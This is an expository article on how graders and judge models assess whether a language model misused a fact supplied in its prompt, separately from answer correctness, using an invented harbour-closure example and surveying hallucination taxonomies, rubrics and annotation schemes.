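# Judging whether a model misused a fact given in its prompt, apart from whether its answer is correct

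## What counts as misusing a supplied fact

The prompt given to a large language model often contains facts that the model should work from, such as a news article to summarise, a page of a company's refund policy, or a date that the user gave three messages earlier. These are supplied facts, whether or not they are true. The model also has parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training, and a response can draw on both. Developers and researchers grade responses in bulk, using human annotators or a judge model, which is a language model or classifier that grades another model's output. Often the grade depends only on whether the final answer matches an answer key. But a response can distort a supplied fact and still reach the right answer, so graders need to judge separately whether the model used the fact properly.

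### Five responses about Lindby harbour

An invented case makes the difference visible. A prompt contains the sentence "Lindby harbour closed on 3 March after a crane fire and reopened on 12 March", followed by a question: could a ship unload there on 5 March? The answer key is "no". Five responses come back:

1. "No, the fire had closed it."
2. "No, a strike closed the harbour from 3 to 12 March."
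3. "No, the fire closed every harbour on the coast."
4. "Yes, 5 March falls outside 3 to 12 March."
5. "Yes, it reopened on 4 March."

A grader who has only the answer key passes the three responses that begin with "no". Checking only against the supplied fact, the grader would instead find three faulty responses: one replaces the fire with a strike, one extends the closure to harbours that aren't in the prompt, and one changes the reopening date. The strike and every-harbour responses are therefore correct even though they misuse the fact.

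Response 4 differs from the others because it gets both dates right but compares them incorrectly, since 5 March falls between 3 and 12 March. That is a reasoning error, and giving the model the dates again would not fix it.

Misremembering means stating the supplied fact wrongly, with another cause, date or person, as when the fire becomes a strike or 12 March becomes 4 March. Misapplication means stating the fact correctly but applying it to an entity, time, place or conclusion that it does not cover, as when a response says that a fire at Lindby closed the whole coast. A response can also invent details about the fact, such as two injured dockers. "Supplied-fact hallucination" covers all of these. The terms describe the text of a response, not the model's memory, and annotators who build their categories from real responses end up with finer ones. Distinguishing misremembering from misapplication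 is still useful because graders check for them differently. A grader can catch misremembering by comparing the names and dates in the response with those in the prompt. To catch misapplication, the grader has to know what the fact covers, because a response may repeat the fact word for word and still misapply it.

Now suppose that the user was wrong and a strike really did close Lindby on those dates. Response 2 becomes true, but it is still unfaithful, because faithfulness (often called "groundedness") is agreement with the supplied material alone, and that material has a fire instead of a strike. Response 1 remains correct and faithful, but it is now false.

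| Response | Matches the key | Faithful to the prompt | True if a fire closed the harbour | True if a strike did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The fire had closed it | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2. A strike closed it | yes | no, misremembers the cause | no | yes |
| 3. The fire closed every harbour | yes | no, misapplies the closure | no | no |
| 4. 5 March falls outside the dates | no | yes, but reasons wrongly | no | no |
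| 5. It reopened on 4 March | no | no, misremembers the date | no | no |

A grader therefore has to judge separately whether a response's answer is correct, whether its claims are true, and whether it is faithful, because none of these determines another. For example, if the harbour reopened on 4 March without an announcement, response 5 in the bottom row of the table would be true, but it would still be unfaithful, and incorrect by the key.

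Some published grading schemes judge correctness separately from faithfulness or grounding. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), people marked 1,800 responses separately for correctness and faithfulness. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, also uses two scales. In one of its examples, a response correctly affirms a constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, an unrelated case. The study labels the response correct but "misgrounded" and counts it as a hallucination. However, its graders score grounding only for correct responses, so they would label responses 4 and 5 from Lindby "incorrect" without recording that one has bad arithmetic and the other a changed date.

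### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers usually call these failures "hallucination", a term whose meaning has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then adopted it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucinated summary as one containing a span of words that the document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. For example, one summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article described him only as a candidate's likely rival. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document does not contain,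 such as the year "2016" in a summary of a mayoral election article that never mentions 2016.

They tested the scheme on 500 BBC articles. Each article had five one-sentence summaries, four from different systems and one by the journalist, and three trained annotators marked every summary. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as hallucinated, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had written theirs as introductions, with background that the articles did not repeat, and the definition counted that background as hallucination. Rates of intrinsic hallucination differed more, at about 7% for the journalists' summaries and 17% to 20% for the systems'. The systems and their rates are long obsolete, but the categories are still used.

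The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" later changed. Maynez and colleagues classify hallucinations by where the material came from. When a summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith calls him Nigel, they class "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name never appears in the article. By that rule the Lindby strike is also extrinsic, and the every-harbour response is intrinsic because it reuses the prompt's own fire and closure. Later papers classify hallucinations by their logical relation to the source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes intrinsic hallucination as output that conflicts with the source and extrinsic hallucination as output that cannot be verified from it. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024) gives examples from travel bookings, where changing a charge of 1,078.84 Canadian dollars to 899.50 is intrinsic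 and adding that the sum would roughly buy a new iPhone 14 is extrinsic. Under this rule the Lindby strike becomes intrinsic because it conflicts with the fire, and the every-harbour response becomes extrinsic because nothing in the prompt rules out closures elsewhere.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a third version, which keeps "intrinsic" for any inconsistency with the input and redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistency with the model's training data. One paper's rate of "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore measure something that another paper does not count. The distinction between misremembering and misapplication does not match the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction in any of the three versions.

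### Factuality and faithfulness

A summarizer always works from a document, but a chatbot often has none, and its mistakes are then about the world. Huang and colleagues revised the classification to cover that situation. Their factuality hallucinations either conflict with real-world facts or make claims that can't be verified against them, such as the extinction of a "Parisian tiger" during the building of the Eiffel Tower. Their faithfulness hallucinations ignore the user's instruction, contradict the supplied context, or contradict the response itself. In their example of contradicting the context, which is the simplest form of misremembering, a retrieved passage puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary puts it in mountain ranges. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) still sorts its benchmark into these five types.

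Self-contradiction is an awkward case. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. Response 4 from Lindby makes the same sort of slip, so it would be a faithfulness hallucination under their scheme. But that label doesn't show that the response kept the closing and reopening dates intact, which is what matters when judging how a model used a supplied fact.

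*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) makes a different complaint, that the split between factuality and faithfulness would treat a response as faithful because it is true. In its example, the prompt gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the response gives 1998, which is true of the world but unfaithful to the prompt. The example is good, but the complaint does not apply to Huang and colleagues, whose category of contradicting the context has no exception for true statements. The confusion comes from an older disagreement over what the "fact" in "factuality" is. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some authors had used the source document as the fact, which makes "factuality" and "faithfulness" mean the same thing. The survey distinguishes them by judging factuality only against knowledge of the world.

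Bang and colleagues want a stricter separation, in which factual error does not count as hallucination. They describe a model trained on data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the Paris games this answer is false, but it agrees with everything the model had access to, so they call it a factuality problem, not a hallucination.

### What different authors call a hallucination

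Many authors use "hallucination" to mean a false claim that sounds plausible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way, while noting that it also commonly means output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The paper opens with a model that gave three different wrong birthdays for Kalai on three attempts, though the question asked for a date only if the model knew it. This definition suits a paper about why models guess when they should admit ignorance, and it matches what most users care about. But it can't identify misuse of a supplied fact. If there really was a strike at Lindby, response 2 contains no hallucination by this definition, even if it misused what the prompt supplied.

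A labelling prompt in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) comes close to this usage but also distinguishes wrong answers from hallucinated ones. Under this prompt, a judge model should flag claims that the reference answer contradicts, claims that contradict each other, and specific details that are false. A vague wrong answer counts as incorrect but not hallucinated, and correct details that go beyond the reference answer are acceptable. Answers are checked against both the reference answer and real-world facts, and a reference answer of just "no" does not conflict with a strike.

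Papers on summarization tend to judge responses against the document alone. The judge prompt in *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) is about as strict as this gets. The judge must disregard everything outside the document and mark a summary false if it contains any information not found there. Under this rule, a summary that mentions the strike is false regardless of what happened at the harbour, and so is one that adds a harmless true remark.

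In the position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose that graders ask whether a legal source licenses the claim a model bases on it. This standard differs from both truth and agreement with the prompt. They formally define warrant as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a legal context k. It holds when the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on the date in question, and has the legal status that the response gives it.

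Their main example is a user who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites a real rule of appellate procedure that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the model has misapplied the rule. The same answer would be acceptable if the opponent were a private company. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) likewise treats overgeneralising the facts in supplied legal documents as a form of intrinsic hallucination.

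However, a response can be faithful and still be unwarranted. A model can, for example, accurately report an authority that a later court overruled. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions, which *Dobbs* ended. In the Lindby example, a response that agreed perfectly with a harbour notice would be faithful but unwarranted if the harbour master had since withdrawn the notice.

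The evidence for the proposal is thin so far, as its authors accept. They wrote six prompts and eighteen responses by hand and labelled 42 pairs of claim and authority. These examples show that a response can cite a real, relevant source and still fail on warrant, but not how often deployed systems do so. They acknowledge that the case for the extra work would weaken if warrant scores rarely changed the outcome relative to existing legal benchmarks. That work is considerable, at roughly 125 to 250 expert hours for 250 prompts. In reply to the objection that lawyers disagree about what a source supports, they say graders should label such disagreements "unsettled".

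Liu and colleagues try to unify the different uses of "hallucination". They argue that calling a response a hallucination presupposes a reference world W (what counts as true), a view V (which part of that world is available to the model) and a conflict policy P (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). Each claim in a response is then true, false or unknown, and the response hallucinates if at least one claim is false. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination while a researcher on general question answering might not, and each would be right relative to their own reference world.

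The scheme handles the strike at Lindby well. Response 2 is a hallucination if the prompt is the reference world, but if the real harbour is the reference world, the verdict depends on what happened there. The claim about "every harbour on the coast" is harder to judge. If the prompt is the whole reference world, the claim may count as unknown, and unknown claims are not hallucinations. The grader would then miss a plain misapplication of the supplied fact unless they also stipulated that the prompt is a complete account. Response 4 has the opposite problem, because the formal definition includes an error that Liu and colleagues seem to want to exclude. They write that hallucination should cover only mistaken pictures of the world, not every wrong answer, yet their definition covers the false claim that "5 March falls outside 3 to 12 March". They are still right to require graders to state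 W, V and P in advance. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures.

### Disputed cases

Graders who agree to judge a response against the prompt still disagree about particular cases. The oldest disagreement is over true additions, such as a response correctly adding that Lindby is a ferry port when the prompt doesn't say so. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether summaries may contain such material, and accepted it where it is true and improves the summary. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were erroneous. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much hallucinated content was true and could supply useful background. These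 results conflict less than they seem to, because Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, which one false word is enough to make erroneous, while Cao and colleagues judged single entities.

Labels for a true addition now range from acceptable to hallucinated. *FaithBench* (2024) classes additions supported by world knowledge or common sense as "benign" hallucinations. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) call the addition of "a city of the United Kingdom" after "Belfast" a factual hallucination. Such a detail passes under the 2026 labelling prompt but fails under the strict summary prompt. The subject of the addition matters when judging misuse. The ferry remark doesn't alter the supplied fact, whereas an unsupplied detail about the fire itself changes the user's account of it.

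Inference is hard to judge because it can't be avoided. Even the answer "no" in the Lindby example depends on inferring that a closed harbour does not unload ships. The guidelines for annotating image descriptions in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) allow a model to place a street in Paris if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, but not to place a generic tropical beach in Thailand. In less clear cases, whether an inference is fair depends on the reader. Maynez and colleagues count "President Obama" as an intrinsic hallucination when the article mentions both Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, but many readers would call that a fair inference. *FaithBench* has a "questionable" category for cases on which annotators disagree.

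When a single response leaves the supplied fact out, this is better described as failing to use the fact than as misusing it. The omission does harm when the fact would have changed the answer, as in "Yes, Lindby is a working harbour", but a bare "No" to the same question is correct and misreports nothing. Definitions based on unsupported words do not cover that "No", and *Hallucination-Free?* classes a correct response without citations as incomplete because it asserts nothing false. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does count omissions as hallucinations, alongside fabrications, errors and conflicts, but it concerns software that stores facts about a user between conversations. Counting omissions makes sense there because if the software fails to record that a user's health has worsened, the old, better status remains on file as current.

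The last dispute concerns supplied facts that are false. A model that knows of the strike might write: "You mention a crane fire, but a strike closed the harbour. Either way, no." Taranukhin and Shwartz give credit for this kind of correction. When a user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, they want the model to point out that she joined the majority. *Hallucination-Free?* applies the same rule to questions with false premises. An example from Bang and colleagues is compatible with this rule, although it counts a true answer as a hallucination. A document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". The user asked what the document contained, and the model answered a different question without saying so.

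The problem does not arise in many benchmarks. Qi and colleagues, for instance, assume that their news articles are accurate, so a faithful summary cannot be false. Where supplied facts can be wrong, a grader who penalises every departure from the prompt will give the same mark to the open correction and to the response that silently replaces the fire with a strike. The open correction states the supplied fact accurately before disputing it, while the silent replacement gives the user no sign that the model has changed it.

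## How a grader reaches its verdict

A grader has to look at individual claims to tell whether a response openly corrected the supplied fact or silently replaced it. Graders usually choose the evidence, split the response into claims, pick out those that depend on the supplied fact, label each one, and combine the labels into a verdict. Some judge models do this in one pass and return only the verdict, but whoever wrote their instructions still made a choice at each step.

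### Choosing the evidence

To check whether a response misused a supplied fact, a judge needs to compare it with the text that supplied the fact, including any document or earlier turn, rather than with other evidence. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, tested a prompting method in which a model repeats the question with tags around its key facts, then tags the places in its answer that use them. One test question was whether a llama could give birth twice during the "War in Vietnam (1945-46)". Under ordinary prompting, a model answered yes because it took the war to be the Vietnam War, giving its dates as 1955 to 1975. Those dates fit a later war, so a judge with a search engine might well accept them, but a judge working from the question alone would see that the response had replaced the user's dates.

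*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detection methods that rely on different evidence. One retrieves passages from outside sources such as Wikipedia, so it tests for factual error. Another instructs a judge model to check each claim against both the supplied context and general knowledge. If a strike really did close Lindby, response 2 ("No, a strike closed the harbour from 3 to 12 March") passes the check against general knowledge but fails the one against the context, and the instructions don't specify which check takes priority.

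Some methods use no source. SelfCheckGPT, which Nguyen and colleagues used for their main hallucination measurement, samples several responses to the same question and has a judge model decide whether the other samples support each sentence. The average score for Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 21.22 with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 14.92 with tags. But this score measures agreement between samples, so a model that described the Lindby fire as a strike every time would get a perfect score.

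In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) generated financial passages full of near-duplicate company names and similar figures to see whether models would mix them up when summarising. One detection method they tried, semantic entropy, groups sampled responses by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group. If every sample lands in one group, the entropy is zero and the method detects nothing. That happened for 99% of the passages on which the model hallucinated. This doesn't prove that the model repeated the same mistake, because the grouping depends on a similarity threshold and may put two summaries together even if they disagree about a company name. But the method still missed errors that a comparison with the passage could have exposed. The study was designed for cases where no trusted reference is available, and such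 methods are reasonable there, but when the prompt supplies the fact, a grader can use the prompt as the reference.

### Splitting the response and selecting claims

A claim, for this purpose, is the smallest statement that a grader can label on its own. Response 2 contains three:

| Claim in response 2 | Label |
|---|---|
| A ship could not unload there on 5 March | supported, by inference |
| The closure ran from 3 to 12 March | supported |
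| A strike caused the closure | contradicted |

Another grader could split the same sentence differently. Treating the closing and reopening dates as separate claims gives four claims, three of them supported. Keeping "a strike closed the harbour from 3 to 12 March" whole gives two claims, one of them supported. Graders should therefore settle on one method of splitting before they compare scores. Cherif has a language model break each response into self-contained propositions, so "it reopened on 4 March" would become "Lindby harbour reopened on 4 March". Otherwise, a judge given only the claim can't tell what reopened.

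Splitting a response into statements can also miss a misapplied fact, because the fault often lies in how the response connects two correct statements. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from a census passage, which lists 52.31% of a city's people as non-Hispanic white and 7.07% as white Hispanic. The question asks what percentage were not white Hispanic. Gemini 1.5 Pro reported and described the 52.31% correctly, but then subtracted it from 100 to get 47.69%. It should have subtracted the 7.07% to get 92.93%. A list of the response's explicit statements would include the correct figure and description. The error appears only if the splitter also writes down the subtraction's assumption that 52.31% of the people were white Hispanic.

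The grader then needs to decide which claims depend on the supplied fact. A reasonable test is whether the claim would have to change if the fact did. All three claims in response 2 pass this test, but "Lindby is a ferry port" fails, so the grader excludes it.

Response 4 ("Yes, 5 March falls outside 3 to 12 March") is harder to grade. Its comparison of dates is an arithmetic error whatever happened at Lindby, so the grader can drop it. The remaining claims are the dates of the closure, which are right, and the conclusion that a ship could unload, which is wrong only because of the arithmetic. If the grader counts the conclusion, response 4 has one supported claim out of two and looks worse than response 2, even though only response 2 changed the fact.

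A grader looking only for misuse should therefore leave conclusions out, or trace each one back to the step that produced it. Nguyen and colleagues do the first, instructing one of their judge models to find contradictions between the reasoning and the question but not to flag final answers. This leaves a small gap when the final answer itself contradicts the question. In one of their puzzles, the bus is the second-newest vehicle, but the response concludes that it is the newest. They rightly list this as a contradiction, although their instruction exempts it because it is also the final answer.

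### Labelling the claims

Four labels cover the Lindby cases. A claim can be supported by the prompt (the fire), contradicted by it (the strike), or not mentioned in it (two injured dockers), or it can apply a fact from the prompt to the wrong thing (every harbour on the coast). Many schemes lack the fourth label. Researchers who study textual entailment, for instance, sort pairs of statements into entailment, contradiction and neutral. Under that scheme, the claim about every harbour would be neutral because the prompt doesn't mention other harbours, and the harmless remark about ferries would get the same label.

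The contradiction judge in *HoT* has only two labels for faults, "contradiction" and "missing context". The second is for responses that ignore a detail affecting the reasoning, such as a condition that something happens only on weekdays. Nguyen and colleagues label the census error "missing context" because the response failed to account for the qualifier "non-Hispanic". That's defensible, but it puts a misapplied figure in the same category as a condition that the response never used. More usefully, the judge must quote the exact words at fault and the exact words of the question that they contradict or ignore, so a person can check the finding by reading two short quotations.

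Responses are harder to label when the supplied text is inconsistent. Another passage in *HoT* describes 1,003 Korean immigrants, made up of 802 men and 231 women and children, but those two groups add up to 1,033. Llama 3.1 70B recopied the passage with 201 in place of 231, which fits the other two figures, and answered that there were 601 more men than women and children. The answer key has 571. "Contradicted" still seems the right label, since the passage gives 231 outright and the response changed it without comment. If the model had pointed out the bad sum and argued for 201, that would have been an open correction.

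### Combining the labels

The simplest way to combine labels is to take the share of claims that the evidence supports. With n claims, of which s are supported, the score is

F = s / n

This is Cherif's faithfulness score, F, and the hallucination score is 1 − F. For response 2, F is 2/3, or about 0.67, so the hallucination score is about 0.33.

Under the stricter rule, a single bad claim is enough for a response to count as hallucinated (s < n), so Response 2 fails. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to models that answer questions about audio clips. Its annotators look for unsupported details even when the main answer is correct, and the benchmark reports the percentage of responses that fail as the hallucination rate.

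The average share of supported claims and the hallucination rate can differ sharply in how reliable they make the same model look. If a model gives ten responses of ten claims each, with one unsupported claim in every response, the average share supported is 0.9 and the hallucination rate is 100%. If all ten unsupported claims are in one response, the average is still 0.9 but the rate is 10%.

Longer responses are also more likely to fail the strict rule. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being bad, about 14% of three-claim responses fail, compared with 64% of twenty-claim responses. A hallucination rate can therefore rise just because a model writes more. The share of claims that are supported doesn't have this problem, but it can hide a serious error. If a summary of a patient's notes makes twenty claims and gets one dose wrong, it still scores 0.95.

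The strict rule is better for judging whether a response misused a particular fact, if the grader applies it only to claims that depend on that fact. If the grader applies it to every claim, a response fails because of the ferry remark. The share of claims supported is more useful for tracking how much of a long document a model gets right. It needs a cut-off to produce a verdict, and response 2 passes with a cut-off of 0.5.

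Some responses never get a verdict. Pawar and colleagues started with 200 financial passages but got valid labels for only 171, because judging failed on the rest. If a judge tends to fail on the most tangled responses, leaving them out will make the model look better than it is.

### Classifiers, generative judges and decision models

An entailment classifier estimates the probability that one piece of text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. For each claim, Cherif's version uses the most similar passage in the context as the premise. The classifier is DeBERTa-v3-large, a fairly small model that its developers trained on MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. The hallucination score is one minus the average entailment probability.

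As an invented example, suppose the classifier gives the three claims in response 2 probabilities of 0.85, 0.98 and 0.01. The average is 0.61, so the hallucination score is 0.39. Using the lowest probability instead, as the strict rule effectively does, would give 0.01 and expose the claim about the strike. Cherif's formula uses only the entailment probability, so it can't distinguish a claim the prompt contradicts from one it never mentions. The classifier also checks each claim against only one passage, so it may reject a sound inference that draws on two.

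A generative judge is a language model that follows written instructions. It can split the response into parts, follow an inference across several sentences, quote the words at fault and explain its decision. It can also apply a distinction it wasn't trained on, such as the one between misremembering and misapplication. However, its verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions, and it can itself hallucinate.

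*HalluScan* gives a reason to test such scores before trusting them. Its judge scored every response nearly the same, and scored correct responses slightly worse than hallucinated ones. Cherif reversed the direction of the scores before comparing methods. However, all the responses came from small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and two of the three question sets had no source document, so the result is weak evidence about judges that check a fact they have been given.

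*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* studies decision models, which return only a label and a probability. This is convenient for bulk grading because a developer can adjust the threshold or send the least certain cases to a person. But "hallucinated, 0.91" for response 2 doesn't show whether the strike or the dates triggered the label. Even an accurate model would need a separate label for each type of error, or a separate call for each claim, to distinguish misremembering from misapplication.

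The boundary between these types isn't sharp. Soi and colleagues use a generative judge, Qwen3.8-27B, but it can reply only by filling in fixed fields. On questions about world knowledge, one field holds the verdict and a second keeps information that a single label would lose, namely whether the response abstained, asserted an answer or accepted a false premise.

### What the instructions ask for

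The wording of a rubric can determine whether a response fails for adding a true fact. Suppose response 1 ("No, the fire had closed it") also mentioned, correctly, that Lindby is a ferry port. The strict summary prompt in *What are Models Thinking about?* would fail the response. The contradiction judge in *HoT* would pass it, since Nguyen and colleagues tell that judge not to flag general knowledge unless it contradicts the question. Cherif's judge would probably pass it too, because general knowledge supports the remark. The strict prompt suits a summary, where readers expect only what is in the document. The *HoT* rule is better for a question with a supplied fact, because it allows harmless background but still catches a changed date. However, it may miss an invented detail about the fire itself, such as the injured dockers, because the detail contradicts nothing.

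Soi and colleagues have a language model draft a separate criterion for every question, based on the question and a text description of the audio clip. Each criterion follows the template "Hallucinated if … Grounded if …". One for the Lindby example might read: "Hallucinated if the response gives another cause, changes a date, extends the closure beyond Lindby or adds details about the fire. Grounded if it answers from the prompt, says that the prompt doesn't settle the matter, or openly disputes the prompt." This would sort all five responses correctly without mentioning the right answer. It works because its writer anticipated the faults, so the quality of a criterion depends on how well its writer can guess what models will get wrong.

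These criteria also separate hallucination from premise correction, which matters in *MISHAP-Bench* because its questions contain traps. In one example, the clip contains only solo piano, and the question is which violin technique the player uses. A response that points out the mistake is grounded, and so is "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", which a criterion requiring an explicit correction would wrongly fail. Soi and colleagues found such problems by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on 1,000 responses, and rewrote the criteria where the two disagreed.

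Adding criteria for each question improved agreement with the human labels more than any other change, including web search. Three versions of the criteria produced agreement of 86.4%, 89.3% and 90.1%. The last figure is probably somewhat too high, since Soi and colleagues refined the wording on the same labelled responses they used to measure agreement.

One of their rules would not transfer well to supplied facts. On questions about world knowledge, a response that rejects a false premise counts as grounded even if it replaces the premise with a wrong fact. That makes sense when the aim is to test whether a model accepts the false premise. But if a user with the Lindby prompt asks how long the strike lasted, and the model replies that there was no strike, only a flood, the rule would count the reply as grounded even though it mistakes the fire for a flood.

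Some rubrics can't test whether a model misused a supplied fact. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) scores large numbers of responses to estimate how often rare failures occur. Its judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait "hallucinating", using a prompt that Chen and others wrote in 2025, which defines the trait as making up facts or details to appear knowledgeable when uncertain. The judge receives the question and the response, but no separate source.

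That works for one of their examples, which asks about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. A response that invents a species name and habitat gets the top score, and one that reports finding no reliable information gets zero. It works much less well for Lindby. If the crane fire appears in the question, the judge can see it but is not instructed to compare the response with it. If the fire appears in a separate document that the judge never receives, the judge can't make the comparison. The definition is also about bluffing, and a model that turns a fire into a strike may not be bluffing. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model used its prompt faithfully.

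### Whether to show the judge the answer key

The most important choice here is whether to give the judge the correct final answer. Nguyen and colleagues use two judge models and give the answer key only to the calculation judge, which looks for arithmetic and logical errors. They instruct this judge to be "VERY skeptical" about flagging errors if the response's answer matches the key, because an apparent error in a correct response is probably the judge's own mistake. They also tell it that if the answer doesn't match, there must be at least one error, which it should find.

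For arithmetic, this is sensible. Suppose that 20% of responses contain a calculation error, that only 5% of those still reach the right answer, and that every error-free response is right. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

odds of an error, given a match = prior odds × P(match | error) / P(match | no error)

The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the new odds are 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. Only about 1.2% of the responses that match the key contain an error. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of the others would raise about four false alarms for each real error, even if it caught every real error. Telling the judge to require stronger evidence before flagging a response that matches the key should remove many of those false alarms.

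The same reasoning fails for many supplied facts. The cause of the Lindby closure doesn't affect whether a ship could unload on 5 March, so a response that gets the cause wrong is as likely to match the key as one that gets it right, and the ratio in the formula is 1. If 20% of all responses get the cause wrong, then 20% of the matching ones do too. A judge that doubts an apparent error more because the answer matches the key will let real errors through for no good reason. Dates are different, since changing one often changes the answer. How much the key helps therefore depends on whether the answer relies on the part of the fact that the model got wrong.

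The opposite instruction, that an error must exist, also causes trouble. Response 4 gets both dates right but the answer wrong. The instruction helps the calculation judge find the bad comparison, but it would push a judge of supplied facts to find a distortion that isn't there. If the answer key were wrong, the instruction would push that judge the same way on entirely correct responses.

The larger problem is that a judge with the answer key no longer assesses misuse independently of correctness. It will tend to undercount the cases of most interest, which are correct responses that misuse the fact and incorrect responses that don't. A researcher might then report that models rarely misuse facts in their prompts when they answer correctly, even though the judge's instructions partly produced that result.

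*MISHAP-Bench* shows that scoring answers by correctness can produce much higher hallucination rates than judging whether they are grounded. Soi and colleagues had people label the groundedness of 1,000 responses from each of two earlier audio benchmarks that score hallucination by correctness. The original scoring had penalised responses that admitted uncertainty, corrected a misleading premise, or gave a supported but incomplete answer.

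A grader can instead make two separate calls, one to judge correctness with the answer key and one to judge misuse without it. The FACTS benchmark also grades in two stages, and the pair of judges in *HoT* is close to this design because the contradiction judge receives only the question and the reasoning. On response 2, that judge could quote the conflict between "a strike" and "a crane fire" without being given the correct answer, "no". On response 4, it should find no contradiction, leaving the faulty comparison to the calculation judge.

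Both judges could miss the error in Response 3 ("No, the fire closed every harbour on the coast"). The prompt doesn't mention other harbours, so the contradiction judge has nothing to quote against it. The calculation judge could treat it as a logical error, but its instructions discourage this because the answer matches the key. Anyone adapting this design to supplied facts should add a misapplication label to the call that doesn't include the key.

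Two calls cost roughly twice as much as one. Hiding the answer key also doesn't fully hide whether the answer is correct, because a capable judge can work out for itself that a ship couldn't unload at Lindby on 5 March. That may sway its view of the rest of the response. For world-knowledge questions, Soi and colleagues address this by telling the judge that it is not assessing whether the response answered the question or answered it well. A grader could also delete the final answer before the misuse call, so the judge sees only "a strike closed the harbour from 3 to 12 March".

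Showing the grader the answer key does no harm when the key itself tests faithfulness. Pawar and colleagues wrote sets of five questions about long regulatory and financial documents. One question in each set can't be answered from the document, so the correct response is "Not provided in context". One set asks for a company's total revenue in 2023, which is in its annual filing, and then in 2003, which isn't. A model that gives the 2023 figure for 2003 has misapplied a supplied fact, and a grader can catch the error with the answer key alone.

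## What human annotators find in responses and reasoning

Researchers test a judge model by comparing its verdicts with labels from people who read the responses against their prompts. If the annotators overlook a changed date and the judge catches it, the judge's correct verdict counts as an error. A judge's score therefore depends on how the annotators worked and how much they missed.

### Marking the words at fault

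*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of labels for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and puts them in the model's prompt. It covers 17,790 responses from six models to 2,965 such prompts. Some prompts contained an everyday question and three web passages. Others called for a summary of a news article, or for an objective overview of a restaurant or bar based on its listing, supplied as structured data, and a few customer reviews.

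The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field. They read each response against its prompt, highlighted the words at fault, and gave each highlighted span one of four types. The Lindby examples here are invented:

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | A plain contradiction of the prompt, such as a wrong name or number | "A strike closed the harbour" |
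| Subtle conflict | A change of wording that shifts the meaning or severity | "The fire slowed traffic at the harbour" |
| Evident baseless information | A detail with no support in the prompt | "Two dockers were hurt" |
| Subtle baseless information | An inference, opinion or sentiment that goes beyond the prompt | "Locals welcomed the reopening" |

These types don't separate misremembering a fact from misapplying it. In one of the paper's examples, a passage about pregnancy recommends 3D ultrasound scans between 20 and 32 weeks and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The response recommends "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotators marked this as an evident conflict, which is also the type for a miscopied number, even though the response copied its numbers correctly and attached them to the wrong claim.

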